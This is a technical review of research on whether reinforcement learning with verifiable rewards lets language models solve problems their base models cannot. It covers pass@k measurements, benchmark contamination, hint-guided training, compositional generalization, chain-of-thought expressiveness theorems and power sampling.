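Familiar benchmarks leave little room to show that a model has gained new capabilities, because small base models solve nearly all of MATH500 within a few hundred attempts. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore built a benchmark from problems that small models failed to solve. They started with 53,682 problems from two public collections and kept those with whole-number answers that a simple program could grade. They discarded any that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, sampled the rest, and kept problems for which a stronger OpenAI model reproduced the reference answer. Finally, they gave a range of small open models 1,024 attempts at each of the 184 remaining problems.

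At least one model failed on 181 of the problems. None of the 11 base models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, solved any of a core set of 41. The problems cover high-school topics, and GPT-5 rated the full set's difficulty for humans at a median of 4 out of 10.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested each trained model on the problems its starting model had failed, counting how many it solved within 1,024 attempts. Three models trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, including both versions of ProRL, solved between 5% and 10% of 115 problems. Skywork-OR1, whose developers had used a higher temperature and other measures to keep it exploring, solved 21% of 99 problems. Two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger model's long solutions solved 59% and 66%. The researchers warn against comparing the Qwen3 results directly with the others, because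 the models differ in much more than training method.

Even these low figures may overstate what reinforcement learning adds. A model that solves a problem in 0.05% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and a 40% chance of solving it at least once in a second batch of 1,024. Some of the 5% to 10% might therefore appear if the starting model tried again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise anyone who uses the benchmark to rerun the starting model for comparison.

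The benchmark also shows how much the boundary depends on the model. Either o4-mini or GPT-5-mini, both OpenAI reasoning models, solved each of these problems in at most two attempts. Better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both could explain this, but the experiment can't separate their effects. All the boundary comparisons described so far used models with at most 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's disappointing early results with small models suggest that models of this size may have the least ability for reinforcement learning to build on.

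### How a rare correct answer disappears

If failed groups provide no training signal, they should leave the boundary where it was, so they don't explain why it shrinks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose a model has one rare family of correct solutions to a problem and one common family of wrong ones. With unlimited sampling, training would always strengthen the correct family, however rare. Real training samples only a few attempts at a time. While the problem produces one failed group after another, updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights, making the model more likely to repeat its usual approaches. The correct family can become too rare to find before the model ever samples it, and after that nothing brings it back.

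On this account, the loss is a side effect of learning other things, not a result of rewarding wrong answers, because a group of eight failures has no effect on training. The loss should mainly affect problems that the base model solves rarely but not never, and Zhou reports that pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Among problems with a base success rate between roughly 0.2% and 10%, the share solved within 256 attempts fell by 39 percentage points.

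The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to skip the usual reward update on such problems. Zhou sampled eight attempts from the original base model at each training problem. If all eight failed, the training replaced the reward update for that problem with a penalty for drifting away from the base model's behavior on it. The success rate with one attempt on the test problems rose from 25.1% under ordinary training to 29.0%. The success rate within 256 attempts rose from 68.3% to 73.0%, higher than the base model's 69.1%.

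If that result holds up, shrinkage is a fault of common training recipes and not an inevitable effect of reinforcement learning. The result needs independent replication because the paper has a single author, uses one model family, and gives conflicting counts of lost problems (201 overall but 654 among the rarely solved ones). The paper also can't independently confirm the crossing curves, because its scores for the base model and for one of its three ordinary training runs are identical to those that Yue and colleagues published.

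### Thirteen parameters

Other researchers have asked how much training has to change inside the model. If a very small adjustment produces most of the improvement, the skill was probably there already. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze all the weights of a model and trained a tiny addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the change is

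$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions in which $W$ already acts, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and many of the network's weight matrices can share them. With 13 of these numbers, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has about 7.6 billion parameters and averaged 40.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 50.1% when it trained only 13 parameters and to 55.2% when it trained all of them, so the 26-byte update achieved about two-thirds of the gain. Training 196 parameters achieved 87% of it. The better-known result, 91% on GSM8K with 13 parameters, is harder to interpret because Morris and colleagues give the untrained score as 76% in their text and 88.2% in a table. The gain could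 therefore be 15 points or less than 4.

Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving competition problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and only need to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Imitation did much worse with so few parameters, scoring 83% on GSM8K. They attribute this to a model having to absorb much more from an example than from a reward. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

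That last consideration is weaker evidence than it seems, because programs have learned Go from scratch with only a win or a loss as feedback. The 13-parameter result is stronger evidence, but mainly against the idea that training installs a new procedure. It doesn't show that the model can solve only the problems it could solve before. A small change that made the model a little more careful at every step could turn a 200-step proof from practically impossible into routine. Morris and colleagues didn't measure success over many attempts, so their experiment can't show whether anything like that happened.

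Small updates also didn't produce the full improvement. Training only 392 parameters raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.3% to 26.7%, while training all the parameters raised it to 40.0%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. One possible explanation, according to Morris and colleagues, is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

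### Random rewards

Qwen models also improved when the rewards had nothing to do with the answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever raised the score must already have been in the model or the prompts.

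This is the most striking evidence for the sharpening view and the easiest to overstate. The effect largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also found that the prompt format used in training didn't suit the Qwen base model, which made its starting score too low. Part of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the model getting used to the format.

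Researchers disagree about what explains the rest. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. When rewards are random, clipping can keep the upward and downward pushes from canceling out, leaving a net push toward what the model already prefers, which for this model includes reasoning written as computer code. Another explanation is that the model had memorized the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, could reproduce the remainder for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) questions whether contamination explains its own results with random rewards, because its training data doesn't appear among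 the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It attributes the effect to changes in how varied the model's output is.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, the "problems" were strings of random tokens, and coin tosses decided the rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so the effect isn't confined to one contaminated model family. The instruction probably brings out useful habits, and some of the random updates happen to strengthen them.

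Memorization also weakens some of the evidence from repeated sampling. If a base model's pretraining data included a problem and its answer, the model will probably reproduce the answer in at least one of several hundred attempts, which makes it seem able to solve more problems by reasoning than it can. High base-model scores on MATH500 are therefore poor evidence that the model could already reason its way to the answers. Programming problems and mathematics problems published after the model's training data was collected are better tests.

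## Evidence that reinforcement learning adds solutions the base model cannot reach

A model can learn to solve a problem even if every attempt at it fails during training, because practice on easier problems can make each step of its reasoning more reliable. Other routes are less gradual. A model may be able to combine two skills it learned separately. A hint may help it solve a hard problem once, and training can then reinforce that success. A model with tools can look up a fact it doesn't know. Researchers have tried all of these, with more mixed results than their papers' titles suggest.

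### Gains hidden by losses

A falling pass@256 curve shows only the net change, so the model could still have learned to solve some new problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times with eight attempts per problem. They then gave saved versions of the model 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three other benchmarks.

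The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of these problems. After two passes through the training set, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By the end of training it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of these gains must be luck. If a model's success rate on a problem hasn't changed, and two batches of 256 attempts contain $c$ correct answers between them, the chance that all of them fall in the second batch is

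$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five. Of the 70 early gains, 43 had a single correct answer and only three had five or more. At the end of training, there were again three gains with at least five correct answers, and 32 losses of problems the base model had solved at least five times.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also point out that the model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive checkpoints. But a success rate that stayed at 0.2% per attempt could produce the same result. A model with that rate would fail all 256 attempts at a problem about 60% of the time, and would then have an even chance of solving it at two consecutive checkpoints out of six. So there is solid evidence for losses, but only weak evidence that ordinary training let the model solve new problems.

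Their explanation for the losses is "overtraining". The chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{256}$, and its slope is

$$256\,(1-p)^{255}$$

The slope is 256 when $p$ is zero and about $4\times10^{-13}$ when $p$ is one in eight. A problem the model solves in one of its eight training attempts is therefore probably well inside the boundary already. More practice on it makes single attempts more reliable but further narrows the range of answers the model gives. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average accuracy on two of the benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The slope leaves out any benefit that practicing one problem has for others, though, and a model can improve on a benchmark it never trained on only through such benefits.

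The researchers then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO produces no update from such a group, so they used a different rule that gives every wrong answer a score of −1 without comparing it to the group's average. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and everything else more likely, including correct answers the model hasn't sampled. On the difficult benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

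A problem can count as "no success" here even if the model could solve it with more attempts. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight training attempts 87% of the time. Many of the practice problems were probably within the model's reach from the start, so the experiment is better evidence about how to avoid damage than about learning something out of reach.

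The method that Chen, Zheng and colleagues recommend gives most of the weight to problems with few successes. It roughly preserved the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks, scoring 96.6% against the base model's 96.2% on MATH-500, 81.1% against 80.9% on Minerva, and 78.5% for both on OlympiadBench. On the 2025 AIME it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. But 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the answer to any given AIME problem, so a model that guesses more widely could get a few more problems right without reasoning any better. Zhou's remedy also kept pass@256 from falling, so the shrinkage was avoidable in two sets of experiments.

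### Hints and worked solutions

Developers can give a model a hint when it gets stuck instead of waiting for it to succeed by chance, as Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) did in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*.

They first measured the effect of ordinary training on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, the starting model could already solve most of the newly solved problems within 16 attempts. The paper calls the rest "capability gain". But failing 16 attempts is weak evidence that a problem was beyond the starting model, because a model with a 4% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 16 about half the time.

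For the hints, GPT-4o wrote short pieces of guidance that suggested a general direction without giving the solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B first attempted each training problem without help. If every attempt failed, it tried again with the hint in its prompt. The aim was for the model to manage later without the hint, so the update weighted each token by the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid q,\,h,\,o_{<t})}$$

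The denominator is the probability of the token $o_t$ when the model wrote it, given the question $q$ and the hint $h$. The numerator is the token's probability under the model in training, which is given the question without the hint. Raising this ratio for successful attempts teaches the model to write the same reasoning without the hint.

These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

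| Training | One attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| Imitating human solutions | 40.4% | 53.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.3% | 67.1% |
| GRPO with a hint after every attempt fails | 51.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO with hints always given | 41.0% | 60.0% |

Hints after failure helped a little, but constant hints removed most of the benefit of training. When the researchers allowed longer answers, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with hints did worse on the 2024 AIME than the one trained without hints, scoring 16.7% rather than 26.7% with one attempt. Sixteen attempts are also too few to show whether training lets a model solve problems the base model cannot. Even ordinary GRPO beats the base model at sixteen attempts, and in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds.

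Teaching may work best on problems the model can almost solve. Nath and colleagues analyze a single small update and find that the extra benefit from a hint is proportional to the model's success rate without the hint. So if the model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, its first success with a hint changes very little.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, provided more help and tested with more attempts. Their method, Boundary-Aware Curriculum RL, has three steps:

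1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it took to get the first correct answer.
2. A teacher model writes full solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the boundary. Some took the model more than 32 attempts, and it never solved the others. The model learns to imitate these solutions.
3. The model practices with ordinary GRPO on a wider set of problems, chosen to be hard but to include enough that it can sometimes solve.

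The researchers repeated this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 was then 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Across the five models, the base models had failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded.

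As reported, this is the largest expansion in any of these experiments, but the numbers are inconsistent. The reported scores imply that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 53 of the 560 test problems, while the paper's count of unsolved problems is 86. That model accounts for 53 of the 226 gains.

Another of the five is an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1. In this test it scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem and solved only 16.7% of the problems within 256 attempts. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had scored 28.9% with one attempt. The larger model's low scores suggest that the test cut off its long answers or failed to parse them. If it cut them off, some of the improvement might come from learning to finish within the length limit.

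The teacher's solutions contain knowledge from outside the model, so the method may just be distillation, which few people doubt can add something new. Cai and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't test a model that only imitated the teacher's solutions. However, their method used only 60 to 103 teacher solutions per model, while DeepSeek used 800,000 samples for its distilled models.

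Nath and colleagues have a better answer. When they trained a model to imitate human-written solutions to the training problems, it did worse than the untrained model at 16 attempts. Outside information alone wasn't enough. The model did better when it had to work out its own solution from a hint, but the hint came from a stronger model. Neither experiment shows that reinforcement learning can get past the base model's boundary without outside help. They are better evidence that a little outside help can improve a model a lot, which is useful to a developer but doesn't answer Yue and colleagues' argument about RLVR alone.

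### Learning to use search results

A tool can let a model solve new problems without any training. In the experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the base model had 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that needed two dependent searches. It answered 3 of them at least once without searching, 67 with one search per attempt and 76 with two. Reinforcement learning counts as expanding the model's capabilities only if it adds something beyond what the tool provides.

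The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions. They trained another copy to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, so that any difference between the two would come from the method and not from the data. The tests included mathematics problems without tools, which neither copy had practiced. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts:

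| Test (100 problems each) | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained by RL over base | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Five gains and one loss is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The result also depends on when training stopped, since a version saved after 850 of the 1,000 steps solved only 78 of the dependent-search questions.

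The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. On the dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitating model couldn't, while the imitating model solved one that the reinforcement-learning model couldn't. A likely reason is that the imitating model tried fewer different sequences of searches. Over 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 on average, compared with about 40 for the base model and 45 for the reinforcement-learning model.

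Sharpening usually helps most with a single attempt, but on the dependent searches the trained model did slightly worse than the base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and better with 64. In the five questions it gained, the base model had usually found the right first paragraph but failed to use it, for example by picking out the wrong name for the second search. The trained model tended to copy the name directly. This is a modest skill, but long research projects consist of steps like this, in which each result determines the next question.

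### Combining skills

If a model could learn skills separately and then chain them freely, practice on short problems would be enough for it to solve very long ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises on data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-operation exercise might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. A chained exercise might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, to give [2, 5, 4, 3]. A mistake at any step usually makes the final list wrong.

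The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on chains. They used the same algorithm and number of training steps for both copies, and rewarded only correct final answers. The training exercises had lengths between 5 and 10, and the tests went up to 30. Length means the size of the list or tree for single operations, and the number of operations for chains. The reported results are averages of three runs.

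Training on single operations made the model better at them but hardly improved its accuracy on chains. Training on chains improved both, even for chains longer than any in training, although accuracy fell as the chains grew. The difference between the two kinds of training was small when the chain repeated one operation and larger when it mixed insertions with deletions. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern on mixed chains. The difference was largest on tasks where the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. On those tasks, the model trained on single operations did each step almost perfectly, but its accuracy on whole tasks soon fell to nearly zero.

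He and colleagues explain this with a bound. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations, the chance of failing a chain of $T$ operations is at most

$$C_T\,\epsilon$$

The factor $C_T$ is at least $T$, and it grows when chains lead to situations that are rare in single-operation practice. With a 1% error rate and 30 steps, the bound can at best guarantee a failure rate of no more than 30%. If the middle of a chain looks unlike anything in the single-operation exercises, the bound may guarantee nothing.

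The researchers also trained a model to imitate step-by-step solutions that a program had generated. It did well on chains of the lengths it had trained on and much worse on longer ones, where the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed more accurate. But the researchers measured accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the base model would have solved the long chains within a few hundred attempts.

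*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that a model needs some practice at combining skills before reinforcement learning can help it combine more of them. The model had to solve several small problems in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements), passing each result to the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems produced large gains if the model had earlier imitated examples with two. If it had seen only single problems, it didn't improve at all, even though it had the separate skills. This may be because failed attempts gave it no signal to learn from.

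Other results are more favorable. Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models to nest functions that transform strings of text. *Select and Improve* summarizes their result as showing that reinforcement learning taught the model to combine skills it already had, and acknowledges that its own finding is "in tension" with this. Wang and colleagues found that practice on single operations improved performance on chains of two to five operations in made-up algebras. The results may differ because the models had different weaknesses. Practicing single operations should help a model that can already follow a chain but makes mistakes on individual steps, while a model that loses track of intermediate results needs practice with chains.

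*OMEGA* (2025) examines the same question in mathematics and distinguishes three kinds of generalization. Exploratory generalization means applying a known skill to harder problems of the same type, compositional means combining skills learned separately, and transformative means adopting a different kind of strategy. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on isolated skills above 69%. Models that had mastered two skills still almost always failed on problems that needed both, with some exceptions where the skills were closely related. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

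A model that learns to combine skills it already has gains a new ability, because the models trained on single operations had the necessary skills but couldn't use them together. Much of human mathematics also consists of known techniques in a combination nobody had tried. A skeptic could still fairly object that combining old skills doesn't show that reinforcement learning can lead a model to a method unlike any it knows. *OMEGA* looked directly for such methods and found almost none, though it did so in 2025 and after training on narrow sets of problems.

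### Does longer training change the picture?

Most of these training runs were short. In *ProRL*, researchers at NVIDIA argued that other groups had stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the NVIDIA team kept a much longer run going by periodically resetting the optimizer's internal state and the reference model. The reference model is an earlier version of the model being trained, and training penalizes drift away from it.

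Yao and colleagues offer a theory of why the length might matter. Let $z_v$ be the score that the network gives to a token $v$ before turning scores into probabilities. For a group of sampled answers, the expected change in that score is

$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta z_v)=\eta\,\pi(v)\,\big(\hat A(v)-\bar A\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi(v)$ is the token's current probability, $\hat A(v)$ is its advantage, and $\bar A$ is the average advantage of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Because $\pi(v)$ multiplies the whole expression, the update to a very rare token is tiny even if its advantage is large.

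They illustrate this with a choice among three actions. One is common and fairly good, one is common and useless, and one is rare and best. At first, training shifts probability from the useless action to the fairly good one, and the best one hardly changes. Once the fairly good action dominates, its probability has little room to grow, and its reward largely sets the average. If the model then samples the best action, that action scores above average and starts to replace the fairly good one. On this account, the boundary shrinks early in training and expands later, so both sides could be right about different stages.

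The example works only if the rare action receives a higher reward than the common one. With right-or-wrong rewards, two correct solutions receive the same reward, so the rarer one has no advantage. The theory fits better when applied to an early choice within a solution. If the usual opening leads to a correct answer 30% of the time and a rare one does so 80% of the time, long training could eventually switch to the rare opening. That would raise the model's success rate on a problem it already solves sometimes, but it doesn't explain how the model would solve a problem on which no opening has ever worked.

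The timing doesn't fit well either. In the run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the gains came early and many later disappeared while losses accumulated, which is the reverse of the predicted order. That run lasted 140 steps and may have ended before the second phase, but Wu and colleagues found that ProRL, which NVIDIA trained for much longer, had still lost more problems than it gained.

Experiments by Yao and colleagues on Qwen2.5-Math-7B partly support the theory. They tracked how varied the model's answers were during training. With ordinary GRPO, the most common training rule, variety fell sharply and didn't recover. The theory's second phase, in which variety rises again, appeared when they used a different algorithm, GSPO. It also appeared when they trained only on below-average attempts, making those less likely without directly reinforcing successes.

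Training with GRPO only on below-average attempts also gave the best result on the 2025 AIME. That model solved 20 of the 30 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model and the ordinary GRPO model each solved 14. Some of the six extra solutions could be lucky guesses, because the model's answers had become more varied than the base model's. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also got better results at 256 attempts with a similar rule, which relied more on discouraging wrong answers. Whether a model keeps its rare solutions seems to depend more on what the algorithm reinforces than on how long training lasts, and the model probably gains some solutions while losing others throughout training.

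## What more computation at answer time can add

A model can solve problems it used to fail if it gets more computation while answering, even with no change to its weights. The extra computation can be parallel, meaning many separate attempts at the same problem, or serial, meaning one longer attempt in which each step builds on earlier ones. Parallel attempts only produce answers the model already gives occasionally. Serial computation can do more, because some problems require a long sequence of dependent steps.

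### Producing an answer and recognizing it

As with Codex, a correct answer among many attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures the loss at this step as pass@k minus the success rate after selection.

The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it can be small. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano 500 software-repair tasks. A single attempt solved 67.0% of them. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the tasks, and the researchers' selection method picked a correct one for 76.4%. The method had no access to the hidden tests that decide whether a repair works. It used language models to reject repairs that looked wrong and then compare the rest in pairs.

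The comparisons don't need to be very accurate. Suppose a judge prefers the correct answer in a pair with probability $\tfrac12+\sigma$. If its repeated judgments are independent, the chance that a majority of $r$ of them is wrong is at most

$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

A judge that is right 60% of the time would need about 150 independent votes to bring the error rate below 5%. Real votes aren't independent, because a judge that overlooks a subtle bug once will probably overlook it again. In the software experiment, one vote per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2%, and more added little. Better information can still help. Letting the judge read the surrounding code raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, using the same attempts from another model.

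In other cases, selection misses nearly all the correct answers that extra attempts add. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of 441 hard problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. Accuracy after selection stayed at about 38%, so the gap between the two grew from 22 to 31 points.

Lean recognizes any correct proof of a theorem that someone has already stated formally, so the limit is then what the model can produce. This was also the main limit in the software experiment. Of the tasks that still failed after selection, 89% had no correct repair among the eight attempts, and doubling the attempts to 16 solved only one more task out of 500. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a task a "blind spot" if the model has no chance of solving it, but they acknowledge that a limited number of failures can't show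 that a task is a blind spot.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. A model that doesn't know when someone was born can't work out whether a proposed date is right. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a Qwen2 model was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them, but describes this result as unlikely to hold for facts in general.

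Even a perfect proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) shows this in an idealized model of generating mathematics. With a checker, a program can list every true statement and no false ones, which captures every valuable statement but may also include infinitely many trivial ones. This matters less for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians already consider it interesting.

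### Why written steps add power

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, it processes all the tokens in parallel. If it must answer immediately, the number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, however long the problem is.

Suppose a model is given a list of $n$ shuffles of five cups and has to work out where the first cup ends up. The obvious method is to update the order of the cups after each shuffle, which takes $n$ steps, each depending on the one before. A faster method combines neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Even this method takes more rounds as the list grows, while the number of layers in the model stays the same.

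Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove how much written steps add. Let $\text{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that a transformer can solve if it writes $t(n)$ tokens before answering a problem of length $n$. Then

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

$\text{TIME}$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about that many steps. $\text{SPACE}$ is the set it can solve with about that much memory. The left-hand side means that a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. Together with earlier results and a separate upper limit on time, this gives:

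| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most, problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | Any problem that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the orders of the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

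These theorems allow the precision of the network's numbers to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs of what a transformer can do also assume an idealized form of attention, the operation that lets one token use information from others. Each part of the attention must average equally over the tokens it selects, and a token can't attend to itself. The proofs also need a slightly generalized version of the usual rescaling between layers. The upper limits hold even without these extra assumptions. The claim that an immediate answer can't solve the cup problem at every length depends on a widely believed conjecture about circuits.

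Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, keep depth and precision fixed, which is closer to real networks. They prove that a transformer writing $T$ tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve, as long as $T$ grows no faster than a polynomial. The proof uses one token per gate. For each position, the network stores the next gate's type and the locations of its inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, another part of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes the result as a token that later gates can use.

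Without written steps, these fixed-precision transformers can't even tell, at every length, whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The proof of this doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. However, the theorem allows different weights for each problem length, so it doesn't show that a single network could handle every length.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. With steps, even networks with few layers could solve it. To check whether the intermediate results helped simply by giving the network more information during training, the researchers trained another version to predict the same results without letting it read them back. That version did poorly, so the benefit came from reusing the written results.

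Generating many immediate answers and taking a vote can't replace intermediate steps. A TC⁰ circuit can run all the attempts in parallel and count the votes, so voting stays within the same limit.

This is a new capability in the sense that the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve within the old budget. But the weights already contained the rule for updating the cups once, and writing lets the model apply that rule repeatedly, so in another sense nothing is new. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a real model can make a mistake at any step.

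The theorems also don't show that post-training adds power, since a base model can write steps too. Post-training may just make it write them more often, and prompting can have a similar effect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a recent base model, reports that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500. For harder problems, the model's developers left the examples out because they can limit how long a model reasons.

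### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's likely solutions even likelier, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve much the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this. If the base model gives a whole answer $x$ the probability $p(x)$, their method aims to draw answers with probability proportional to

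$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has a 40% probability and only one continuation. Opening B has a 60% probability but splits evenly between two continuations, so each of its full solutions has a 30% probability. A temperature of 1/4 raises the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 100%, which leaves A with only a 16% chance. Doing the same to the probabilities of full solutions gives A a 61% chance, because A leads to the most likely solution.

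Computing these probabilities exactly would mean adding up over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm decides whether to keep the new version $x'$ or the old version $x$. It keeps the new one with probability

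$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

4. After ten rewrites, the model goes on to the next block.

Here $q(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ as a rewrite of $x$. Nothing in this process checks whether the answer is correct. The table compares the method with ordinary sampling, a low temperature and GRPO training on mathematics problems. All scores are for one final answer per problem:

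| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
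| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

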